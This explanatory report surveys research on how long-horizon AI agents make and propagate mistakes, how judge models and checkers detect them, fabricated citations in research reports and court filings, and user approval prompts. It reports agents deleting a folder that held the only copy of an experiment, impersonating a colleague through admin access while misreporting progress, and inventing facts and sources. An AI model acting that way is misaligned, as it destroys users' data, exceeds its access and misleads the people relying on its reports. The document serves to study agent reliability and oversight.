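Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 recorded runs on more realistic tasks in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. In 1,851 runs an agent typed commands into a Linux terminal, in 565 it fixed reported problems in real software, and in 102 it analysed biological data. The paper calls the terminal tasks "computer use", but they are not browsing. The terminal and software runs averaged about 30 steps, with a maximum of 200, and used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so current agents probably make fewer mistakes.

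A step counted as wrong if the agent committed to a decision instead of only reading something, the decision was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also took a label for every step from existing datasets and verified it.

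About 1,100 runs contained a first mistake. The agent recovered and solved the task in 30.5% of these. In 38.5%, it never detected the mistake, according to a model that read the agent's later reasoning. Agents that noticed had usually received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. The researchers call the recovery and detection figures directional because they come from smaller samples than the rest of the study.

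Noticing a mistake did not help much. In terminal tasks, agents solved the task in 18% of the runs where they noticed the first mistake and 16% of those where they didn't. In software work, the figure was 76% either way. Rahman and colleagues attribute the large gap between the two kinds of work to feedback. A programming agent can see from a failing test that something is wrong, and from a passing test that the repair worked, even if it never works out what its mistake was. Mistakes in the software tasks may also have been easier to recover from.

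Websites give feedback mainly about whether an entry is valid. A booking form will reject a card number with a missing digit but accept the wrong month.

In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct. That figure includes runs in which annotators found no decisive mistake, which made up about 43% of failed runs. The researchers describe these as failures that built up gradually, and they end on a correct step by definition. Based on the published counts, roughly seven in ten of the failed runs with a marked mistake also ended on a correct-looking step. The end of a run is therefore a poor place to look for signs of trouble, although the 84.1% overstates how often the last step looks correct after a clear mistake.

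A successful result can also hide damage. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished the project, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. Rahman and colleagues found between 3 and 14 solved runs with an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. Such runs are rare, but a user who checks only whether the agent delivered the requested item would miss the damage.

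### Wrong steps come in bursts

The step labels show how often one wrong step follows another. The table's first two rows come from Rahman and colleagues, and the last row is derived from their step counts. The other two rows come from a simple model explained below.

| | Software work | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a right step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
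| Average length of a burst of wrong steps (model) | 1.7 steps | 2.4 steps |
| Long-run share of wrong steps (model) | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Share of wrong steps in the recorded runs | 4.3% | 10.9% |

In the *two-state model*, an agent is either "right" or "wrong" at each step, and its chance of switching depends only on its current state. In terminal tasks, an agent that is right goes wrong at the next step with probability 0.053. An agent that is wrong stays wrong with probability 0.581 and recovers with probability 0.419. A stretch of wrong steps therefore lasts 1/0.419, or about 2.4 steps on average, and a stretch of right steps lasts 1/0.053, or about 19.

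In the long run, the agent must enter the wrong state as often as it leaves it. If *w* is the share of steps that are wrong, then

*w* × 0.419 = (1 − *w*) × 0.053

which gives *w* = 0.053 / 0.472, or about 11%. If errors were independent, the chance of a wrong step would be 11% after any step. Here it is half that after a right step and five times that after a wrong one.

The same number of errors does less harm when the errors are bunched together, because more runs have none. The recorded terminal runs averaged 31 steps. If errors were independent and occurred at the observed rate, about 3% of 31-step runs would contain no wrong step. The two-state model, starting from the right state, predicts about 18%. Of the 1,851 runs, 1,022 (55%) had no wrong step.

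Some runs were much shorter than 31 steps, which accounts for part of the remaining gap. The rest is probably because some agents are stronger and some tasks are easier. An agent's average error rate per step is therefore a poor guide to the chance that a particular run is sound.

### Does one error cause the next?

Differences between runs can also make it look as if one error causes the next when it doesn't. Suppose that 81% of all steps belonged to easy runs with no errors, and 19% to hard runs in which each step independently had a 58% chance of being wrong. A wrong step would then be followed by another wrong step 58% of the time, and a right step by a wrong one about 5% of the time. These rates match the terminal data, even though no step in this example affects the next.

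The timing of the first mistake rules out this extreme case, in which the first mistake would usually come in the first or second step. In the 541 failed terminal runs that the researchers selected for their benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 7 and the average at 12.4. Agents typically worked correctly for a while and then went wrong several times. The first mistake may have led to the others, or the agent may have reached a hard part of the task where it would have made several mistakes anyway. The experiment with rewritten conversations does isolate the effect of earlier mistakes, but the effect disappeared in reasoning models.

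Rahman and colleagues also used a model to sort mistakes into fresh ones and consequences of earlier ones. The fresh share fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. Rejected commands and repeated actions were the most visible mistakes, but most of them were consequences of earlier mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes and 35% of mistakes overall. A second model agreed only moderately on which mistakes were fresh, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, someone who spots an odd action late in a trace should probably look for its cause in earlier steps.

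Whether errors appear in bursts also depends on how annotators define a mistake. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) marks every step that depends on an earlier error as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated, so its labelling rule itself produces bursts. Rahman and colleagues judged each step on what the agent knew at the time, so a sensible step based on an unnoticed mistake could still count as right. The bursts in their data are therefore better evidence that agents make new mistakes after old ones, but their labels miss some of the harm that earlier mistakes do to later steps.

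Other evidence also suggests that errors are not independent. Song and Cai's conference paper *World Model Science* (May 2027) tracked how far agents' picture of a task departed from the truth. In simulated shop customer service, a model that assumed independent errors could reproduce the average error rate but not the large bursts. A two-state model came closer. In question-answering tasks, agents often kept taking valid actions after their overall picture had become wrong.

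*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model is a baseline that assumes no effect, so that departures from it stand out. The survey describes one departure in a test where models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop and rarely recovered. The *pⁿ* model predicts that success declines steadily as tasks get longer, but these runs mostly either went well or went badly wrong, and nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen.

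### Where the first mistake enters

A small misunderstanding can spoil the rest of a web task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* describes an agent that clicked through to one person's profile and assumed it had arrived while the slow page was still loading. The browser was still showing someone else's profile, so the agent's next actions applied to the wrong person. Another agent, which had to find the answer with the most upvotes, left the page sorted by newest and cited a recent comment with few votes as the top answer.

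Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied where errors enter in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents, some of which included a web-browsing agent. The typical error entered 18% of the way through the run and produced its visible symptom much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. These findings call for caution because a model annotated the runs, and models are not very good at finding first mistakes. In 37 of 88 runs, the model placed the origin earlier than the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, though the model and the humans were answering slightly different questions.

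The paper opens with a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the pages it saw showed that something was wrong. A user who checked near the end would have seen the agent waiting for a reply, which is reasonable after sending a message.

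### Judge models and the first mistake

If software could find the first mistake, it could stop the run or tell the user where to look. Rahman and colleagues tested whether models can do this with TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 of their labelled runs. They gave six judge models the full record of each run and asked for the number of the first wrong step. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the failed software runs, finding the step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on the failed terminal runs, with 32.3%. On the biology runs, which were much shorter, the best score was 63.2%.

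The judges were often close to the right step. When the researchers accepted any answer within three steps of it, the best scores rose to 48.7% for software and 54.2% for terminal tasks. That would be good enough for a person willing to read a few steps on either side. Exact-match scores also slightly understate the judges' accuracy, because the human annotators didn't always agree.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to tell whether a run failed at all. The best judges' scores are higher on this task, but only slightly above what a judge would get by flagging every run without reading any. On F1, which combines how many failures a judge catches with how often its alarms are right, the best judges reached 69.9% for software and 88.2% for terminal tasks. Flagging every run would score 67.5% for software and 85.7% for terminal tasks, where three-quarters of the benchmark's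 runs were failures. The table shows two of the judges' errors, as implied by the published scores.

| Judge model | Tasks | Failed runs it missed | Correct runs it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Software | 18% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | Terminal | 2% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 68% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal | 8% | 51% |

A user who got a warning on 80% of correct runs would soon learn to ignore the warnings. A judge that misses 68% of failures would give no warning on those runs, which would reassure people who might otherwise have checked.

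Judges do better on shorter runs. Fan and colleagues tested 20 models on runs that mostly used web search and other tools and averaged about 3 to 16 steps, depending on the task and outcome. The best model correctly identified the first error, or correctly found no error, in 65.8% of runs. This score isn't directly comparable with the ones above, which don't count error-free runs. When the judges were wrong, they tended to label a harmful or pointless step as correct.

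### Scout, a small trained checker

Models seem able to learn to find mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 labelled runs. The main difficulty was that about 91% of all steps are right, so a checker that approved every step would be about 91% accurate but never find a mistake.

To avoid this, the researchers based most of Scout's reward on the product of two rates, calculated for each failed run: the share of right steps it approved and the share of wrong steps it caught. Approving everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and rejecting everything also scores 0. Averaging the two rates would have scored either strategy 0.5.

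Scout located first mistakes better than the large judge models it was compared with, and it also helped choose among several attempts at the same task. The researchers had about five recorded runs for each of the 89 terminal tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 81.8% of the tasks in a single attempt. When Scout chose the run that looked best, the success rate rose to 90.2%, a gain of seven or eight tasks that cut the failure rate almost in half. When Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far larger model, chose the run, the success rate was 84.3%.

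The gains elsewhere were smaller, from 75.6% to 78.0% on software tasks and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the biology tasks, which were not in Scout's training data. Most of the runs in that data came from terminal tasks, so a version for browsing would probably need labelled browsing runs.

Choosing among attempts also works better for searching than for buying. An agent can easily search for a flight five times and show the user the best result. For a purchase, each attempt has to stop after the agent fills the basket and before it pays, because the agent can't make five bookings and keep only the best one.

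### Judges of browser tasks

Judge models have a somewhat better record on browser tasks, where developers mostly use them to check whether the agent succeeded. *Fara-7B* (2025), a report on a small browsing model, combined three judges that used different methods to evaluate each run. Their combined verdict matched the human one 83.3% of the time. They passed 16.7% of the runs that people had marked as failures, and failed 18.4% of the runs that people had marked as successes.

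At these rates, a judge would be a useful filter. If an agent succeeds on 62.3% of tasks, like the best ones in *WebArena-Pro*, about 38% of its results are wrong. Among the results the judge accepts, about 11% would be wrong. The judge would also reject nearly a fifth of the good results, which the user would lose or have to check by hand. This assumes that the judges would do equally well on a different agent and harder tasks, which is optimistic.

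A stronger model doesn't always make a much better judge. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared two established judges of web tasks with a new design. Moving an established judge to the newer GPT-5.2 improved it only modestly, so most of the new design's advantage came from how it was built. Judging is hard partly because, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out, later steps depend on earlier ones, sometimes over hundreds of steps. A judge therefore has to follow the whole path to know whether any one action made sense.

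Better evidence makes checking much more accurate. In *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, was given the correct answers and agreed with human graders on 48 of 50 web results. Agreement was easier because most of the results were wrong, but the model accepted only one wrong result and rejected only one correct one. Users can't check results this way because they wouldn't need an agent to find an answer they already had.

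*OpenComputer* (2026) compared two checkers on the same 120 completed computer tasks, using the same checklist. A judge model that inspected the record of each run matched human judgments on 95 tasks, while a program that read the application's actual state, such as the contents of a saved file, matched them on 113. Some runs looked about right on the screen even though the work wasn't done. Users can sometimes check the actual state themselves, for example by looking at the order history after an agent makes a purchase.

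### Checkers with the same blind spots

Adding more checkers makes up for a weak one only if they miss different errors. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its errands wrong and each checker catches 80% of the errors outside its blind spots. In the first column of results below, the checkers have no blind spots, and each has an independent chance of catching every error. In the second, half of the errors fall in a blind spot that the agent and all the checkers share.

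| Number of checks | Errors left, no shared blind spot | Errors left, half in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 2% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 5.04% |

If the checks share a blind spot, the error rate can't fall below 5%, however many checks the user adds. The later checks also make the result look safer than it is, because three approvals seem more convincing than one.

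A checker can share the blind spots of the agent it checks, most clearly when an agent checks its own work. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their running total at every turn. Some did better at first but later did worse because the rechecking used up the space available for the conversation. Reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

An agent also often repeats its mistakes when it tries the same question again. Fan and colleagues tested eight attempts at each of a set of research questions, many of which required web searches. The most common answer was correct on 49.1% of the questions. At least one attempt was correct on 77.4%, so for more than a quarter of the questions a correct answer was available but was not the most common one. All eight attempts were wrong on the other 22.6%, where no way of choosing among them could have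 helped. The best judge-based method in the test chose correctly on 64.2% of the questions.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* reports an experiment on monitoring AI systems in which three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor, for the same amount of computing. The survey also hypothesizes that the signals used to train agents and the tests used to evaluate them share mistaken assumptions about what counts as progress, so the tests would partly miss the resulting errors. It found no demonstrated case of this.

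Two models can still make the same mistake if they look at the same ambiguous page. Suppose a user wants a hotel for 7 June and the agent books through a British site, which shows the arrival date as 06/07. The agent reads this the American way, as 7 June, but the date is 6 July. A judge model given the same screenshot may well misread it too, and so may an American user. The confirmation email, with the date written as "6 July", would show any of them the error.

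## Research reports: how an early false claim reaches the final page

A deep research system is a browsing agent that reads many web pages and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. The system doesn't buy or send anything, so its mistakes do no harm until somebody uses the report. But an early mistake can change both what the system reads next and what it writes.

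*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a loop. The system plans a step, usually a search query, and a search engine returns some pages. The system then takes notes on them and uses the notes to plan the next search. After enough rounds, it writes the report.

Suppose a user asks for a report on a battery recall for an electric bicycle. The first page gives the year of the recall as 2022, but the system writes 2023 in its notes. The manufacturer also recalled a charger in 2023, so the next search returns pages about the charger. The system summarises those pages accurately and writes a report advising the owner to replace the charger and keep riding. The only false statement is the year in the first note, but it has left the owner with a dangerous battery.

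### Tracing a later error to an earlier one

Zhan and colleagues collected runs from six deep research systems on 100 tasks and split them into individual claims and planned actions. They compared each claim in a report with the pages it cited. If those pages didn't support the claim, the researchers searched everything else the system had retrieved. They counted the claim as miscited if they found support there and as fabricated if they found none.

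A language model then read each planned action together with the user's request and the relevant earlier findings. It looked for actions, such as the search for a 2023 recall, that made sense on their own but relied on a fabricated claim. The researchers drew the errors as a graph, with an arrow from each error to any that came from it. They could then find the error that started each chain by following the arrows backwards.

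The researchers divided every run into three equal stages. In the Gemini and OpenAI systems, over 57% of source errors occurred in the early stage. The one open-source system, from Salesforce, was stable at first but made more than 40% of its errors in the late stage. The researchers attribute this to difficulty staying coherent as material piles up.

The 57% is less striking than it looks, because an early error has more steps left to affect. Suppose that errors occur evenly throughout a run, and each has the same small chance of spoiling any later step. An error at the very start can affect the whole run, while one at the very end can affect nothing. The share of source errors that fall in the first third is then

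1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56%

So the systems may have been no more error-prone at the start than later. The early notes are still the best ones to check, since more of the work depends on them.

Misdirected actions based on earlier false claims were also rare, making up 1.2% of Gemini's actions and 0.6% of OpenAI's, even though the researchers had chosen tasks that tend to cause errors. Runs they audited by hand averaged about 155 actions, so 1.2% would be about two actions per run. Two bad searches can do little harm or, as with the bicycle, ruin the report, and the percentage doesn't show which happened.

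The systems relied mostly on what they found first and used less of the later material, even though it was more relevant. A page that could correct an early mistake may therefore have little influence if the system finds it late in the run.

Half of the tasks had short answers that the researchers could mark right or wrong. Wrong answers usually came from a note that drew a conclusion the retrieved pages didn't support. The researchers had altered 25 of these questions so that they should have no answer, for instance by changing the date of a shipwreck from Easter Sunday to Halloween. Gemini's system handled none of the 25 correctly. Salesforce's got 80% of them right, but it failed every question that did have an answer.

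### Which component made the error

Many open-source systems divide the work among several models. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026). They used 20 research questions to study the three systems that led an open-source ranking in May 2026.

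The researchers started from sentences in the final report whose citations didn't support them. They compared each sentence with the material the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had added something or mishandled a citation, they attributed the error to it. If it had passed the material on faithfully, they repeated the test on the component that wrote the material, and kept working backward until they found a fault or reached an original web page.

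One of the chains they found concerned the US Space Force's new office for cislunar space, the region between the Earth and the Moon:

1. The search tool summarised several pages about the office. It added that the office would share its tracking data with NASA, allies and civilian users through joint databases, which none of the pages said.
2. The researcher repeated the claim in its notes and attached links to two real articles.
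3. The orchestrator wrote in the report that there were plans to put tracking data into shared databases. It kept both links and added a third.

The researcher and the orchestrator both represented their material faithfully, and the false claim reached the reader backed by three real articles. In another chain, a researcher invented a procedure for scheduling cloud servers, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator shortened this to a general remark about schedules, which removed the made-up commands that an engineer could have tested in a minute.

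The table shows how well each system's citations supported its claims and where the errors came from. A statement counts as invented if it goes beyond the material the component received. The remaining errors were citation faults, such as a missing link or reliance on a note that had no source.

| System | Claims supported by their citations | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were invented statements |
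|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In MS-Agent, the other 47.4% of errors came from a component that drafts the report, so all the traced errors arose during writing. Some of its reports cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. TrajectoryKit, which ran on a small model throughout, often attached invented statistics to real sources.

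The orchestrator isn't necessarily the most error-prone component. In AI-Q, 30.9% of the orchestrator's sampled sentences contained a mistake, compared with 70.8% of the researcher's. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reach the report because the orchestrator doesn't use every note. The tracing method also works backward and stops at the first fault it finds, so if both components got a sentence wrong, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator. The labels are imperfect too, since the judge model matched human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

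### Where to check a report

Zhan and colleagues find that the errors that lead to more errors mostly occur early. Hirsch and colleagues looked instead for sentences that their citations don't support, and find that most errors arise when the system writes the report. Both can be right because they count different things. The bicycle report would do well on Hirsch and colleagues' measure, since its sentences about the charger match their sources.

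A user who wants to check a sentence should open the page it cites. Reading the cited articles would have exposed the Space Force claim, but comparing the report with the system's notes would not have, because the notes contained the same claim. Checking the source works whichever component made the error. It takes perhaps two or three minutes per citation, which few readers spend, as Pew's data on AI Overviews showed.

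Opening the citations wouldn't help the bicycle owner much. That error is easier to catch near the start, by comparing the first few notes with their source pages before the system bases more searches on them. If the report is finished, the owner can compare the recall it describes with the one they asked about.

A claim can fail a citation check without being invented. About 41% of AI-Q's claims lacked full support, but fewer than a third of its errors were invented statements, so roughly one claim in eight was invented. For most of the others, the system had a basis for the claim but cited it badly. A reader with limited time could first check the claims that would change a decision, then look for precise figures that don't appear in the cited source.

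Developers can prevent some of these errors. The components that condensed one page at a time made far fewer mistakes than those that combined several. When Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator raw excerpts from single pages instead of the researcher's notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 questions. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked about as well. Neither change reduced the quality of the reports, but both gains are only slightly larger than the margin of error.

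### Invented citations in court filings

Court decisions are the best public record of what happens when nobody checks a citation. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions in which a party relied on material an AI had made up, usually a citation. The legal software vendor Vaquill reports that the database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States.

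The number has grown quickly. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) estimated 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. The database has therefore gained about five cases a day since then, although some additions may be older decisions found later. It can't include false citations that no court noticed, so it doesn't show how common false citations are.

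The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Charlotin lists ten fabricated authorities and attributes them to ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case it had supplied was real, and ChatGPT said yes. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

The lawyers could have looked up the cases in a legal database before filing. Checking ten cases at three minutes each takes half an hour, or $200 of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. This catches nearly every invented case, so with a $5,000 fine at stake, the check is worth its cost if the chance that the filing contains an invented case is above about 4%. The true threshold is lower because this calculation doesn't include the harm to the client and to the lawyers' reputations.

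Specialised tools don't remove the need for this check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems, even though these systems retrieve real documents. The rates come from test questions, so they don't measure how likely a particular filing is to contain an invented case.

A more recent British ruling involved errors that looking up case names would miss. In *UK and R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, decided by the Upper Tribunal on 17 November 2025, Charlotin counts one fabricated authority and four that the lawyer misrepresented. The outcome was a referral to a professional regulator, with no fine listed. Searching for all five cases would have exposed only the fabricated one. To catch the other four, somebody had to read the rulings and compare them with the filing, which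 could take several hours.

Opposing lawyers and court staff can do the same checks, but then the mistake burdens other people. Judges have complained that false citations distract from the merits of cases, Bloomberg Government reports. At least one US state has amended its court rules in response. Filings there must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library.

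Neither ruling shows that a browsing tool was involved. In *Mata*, the lawyers relied on text from a chatbot. In *Munir*, the database lists the use of AI only as "implied" and names no product. These cases are evidence about unchecked citations, but not about how often a deep research system's errors end up in court.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their welfare obligations. The review cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

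Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, spotted the problem. The review credited a law professor at the same university with a book that Rudge had never heard of, on a subject outside the professor's field. Rudge caught the error much as Geoffrey Fowler caught the $13 internet plan, by knowing what the answer should look like. He might have missed a fake book credited to a scholar he didn't know.

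Deloitte confirmed some footnotes and references were wrong. It produced a corrected version in October and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte's staff could have checked the references before delivering the review, and the department could have checked them before publishing it. The original listed 141 sources. Looking them all up at three minutes each would take about seven hours and cost about A$2,100, assuming a rate of A$300 an hour. That is about half a percent of the fee, so even a 1% refund would have cost Deloitte twice as much. Looking up the titles would have exposed the works that don't exist, and searching the text of the judgment would have exposed the false quotation in a few more minutes.

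In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for part of the work. It did not say that the tool had searched the web or produced the false references. The case therefore shows the harm in skipping an easy check, but it isn't a documented example of an error spreading through a browsing agent's run.

### Why expert readers miss bad citations

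Academic reviewers are better placed than most readers to catch a bad citation, but they rarely check them all. For *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 reviewers and surveyed 203 others in computing research. The interviewees gave citations low priority and checked only some. The researchers also read the reviewing guidelines of six leading conferences, none of which explained how to assess whether a citation supports its claim.

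The work of checking citations helps explain this. Papers at CHI, a large conference on human-computer interaction, cited about 15 works on average in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024. At three minutes per citation, a reviewer would now need four hours to confirm that the sources exist and glance at each one. Fang and colleagues cite an analysis of 17,000 papers from three language-technology conferences, which found hallucinated citations in about 300 of them.

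A misleading citation can also spread without AI. A short letter published in 1980 stated that addiction was rare among hospital patients given narcotics. Other papers have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids aren't addictive. By 2017, researchers had found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. A deep research system researching the subject today could find many papers repeating the broader claim, and could cite any of them accurately.

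## Approval prompts and signed purchase limits

A user has to catch a wrong purchase before the agent pays, or try to get a refund. Many browsing agents therefore show approval prompts, which ask the user to allow an action before the agent takes it. Some companies are also building ways for users to set limits in advance, so that an agent can buy without asking each time.

### What current products ask

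OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) presents a payment feature for ChatGPT's agents that requires a security check for every purchase. The feature launched in November for US subscribers to the Pro plan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The payment network then issues a token, a substitute card number, so the agent never sees the real one.

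Operator bought Fowler's eggs without asking. An agent that pays through the Wallet can't easily skip the approval prompt, because it has no card number until the user approves. The Wallet presumably can't protect a card already saved in a shop account, because a logged-in agent could still use it.

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for an agent that works in the user's browser. In manual mode, the newer side panel prompts the user before each action to allow it once, allow everything on that website, or refuse. In the older panel, the user first approves a plan that lists websites and an approach, and Claude asks again before sensitive steps such as downloading a file.

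In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks those it finds unsafe and asks the user only when needed. According to the guide, the last mode skips all approvals, yet Claude needs explicit permission in every mode to enter potentially sensitive information into a website.

Anthropic advises users in automatic mode to closely review what Claude does, or switch to manual mode, when the work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files. Review matters because the prompts in automatic mode depend on the kind of action, not on whether it is correct. Typing a passport number into a form should trigger a prompt, but picking the wrong month in a hotel's calendar may not.

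The documentation is inconsistent about purchases. The guide lists them among the actions Claude can't take under any settings, but *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Claude for Chrome has documented controls requiring users to approve purchases.

Decodo, a vendor of web data tools, compared 45 AI agents, according to Lagonsin's article. Of the 35 agents documented as handling multi-step tasks, 51% had no documented confirmation step before irreversible actions. Seventeen agents could run without an active user session, and seven of those had no documented confirmation step. Only Amazon Nova Act and ChatGPT Desktop were documented as both completing a purchase and pausing before the final commitment.

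Decodo scored the vendors' public documentation and tested only selected claims. Some agents may ask for confirmation even though their documentation doesn't mention it, and others may not show a prompt that their documentation describes. The 51% figure is therefore better evidence of how little buyers can find out beforehand than of how often agents act without asking.

### Why people stop reading prompts

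Each approval that turns out to be harmless gives the user a reason to pay less attention to the next one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue."

Some of the decline is reasonable. Suppose a user starts with no idea how often a prompt hides a mistake. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from a short record, puts the chance after *n* harmless prompts at

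1 / (*n* + 2)

After eight harmless prompts, the estimated chance of a mistake is 10%, and after 38 it is 2.5%. If reading a prompt carefully takes 10 cents' worth of the user's time and catches 80% of mistakes, and a typical mistake costs $5, reading breaks even at 2.5%. After further harmless prompts, the user expects to lose less by clicking "Allow" without reading.

After 38 prompts to approve opening menus and changing filters, the 39th may be to approve a $2,000 holiday. The earlier prompts reveal little about whether the agent chose the right holiday. If all the prompts look alike, the user can't tell that this one is different without reading it.

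Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about 83% of testers approved the command early on. None of their own files were at risk in the test environment, which may have made them careless from the start. The fall may also be partly due to differences between testers, unless the dangerous prompt came at a random point in the session.

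Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show inattention, since careful users would approve 97% of prompts if 97% were fine. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They may find it easier to disagree with a plan, which involves choices of method, than with a routine command. Still, people seem to engage more with an occasional question about the whole task than with a stream of questions about its steps.

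Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The company has a stake in the comparison, but the gap is very large. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused only six that the check allowed.

The check is less reassuring for ordinary mistakes because it targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Buying the wrong size of shirt looks like a normal purchase, so the check would be unlikely to block it.

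### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

The longer people use an agent, the more often they let it act without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions auto-approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks new users rarely need to interrupt because they check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

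That is plausible, but other explanations fit too. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users toward approving each step. The users at 750 sessions are also unusual. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published in February must have averaged about five a day. These users may have worked differently from the start.

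Many interruptions are unrelated to catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help or had changed the requirements. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

A complacent user could therefore have the same interruption rate as a vigilant one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 turns contain a serious mistake, and two users each interrupt 90 turns, a rate of 9%. One of them stops 60 of the mistakes. The other interrupts when the agent is slow or plans change, and stops nine mistakes by luck.

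To tell these readings apart, researchers would need to know where the mistakes were. They could plant errors in tasks of similar difficulty and follow the same people as they gained experience. Anthropic's reading would be supported if the share of errors that people stopped in time held steady or rose. If that share fell while interruptions rose, people would be monitoring less despite interrupting more. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who regularly delegated long tasks were not detectably better at catching errors, which is weak evidence against Anthropic's reading.

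Interrupting the agent is also a weaker safeguard on the web than in programming. A programmer who interrupts late may lose only a few minutes, but a shopper has to interrupt before the agent clicks "Pay".

### What a signed limit records

Payment companies expect people to stop approving purchases one by one. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* quotes the Visa executive Jack Forestell, who imagines a user approving a thousand purchases, after which "your agent says, 'Do you want me to just not check?'" A thousand approvals without an objection would be a poor reason to stop checking if the user hadn't read the requests.

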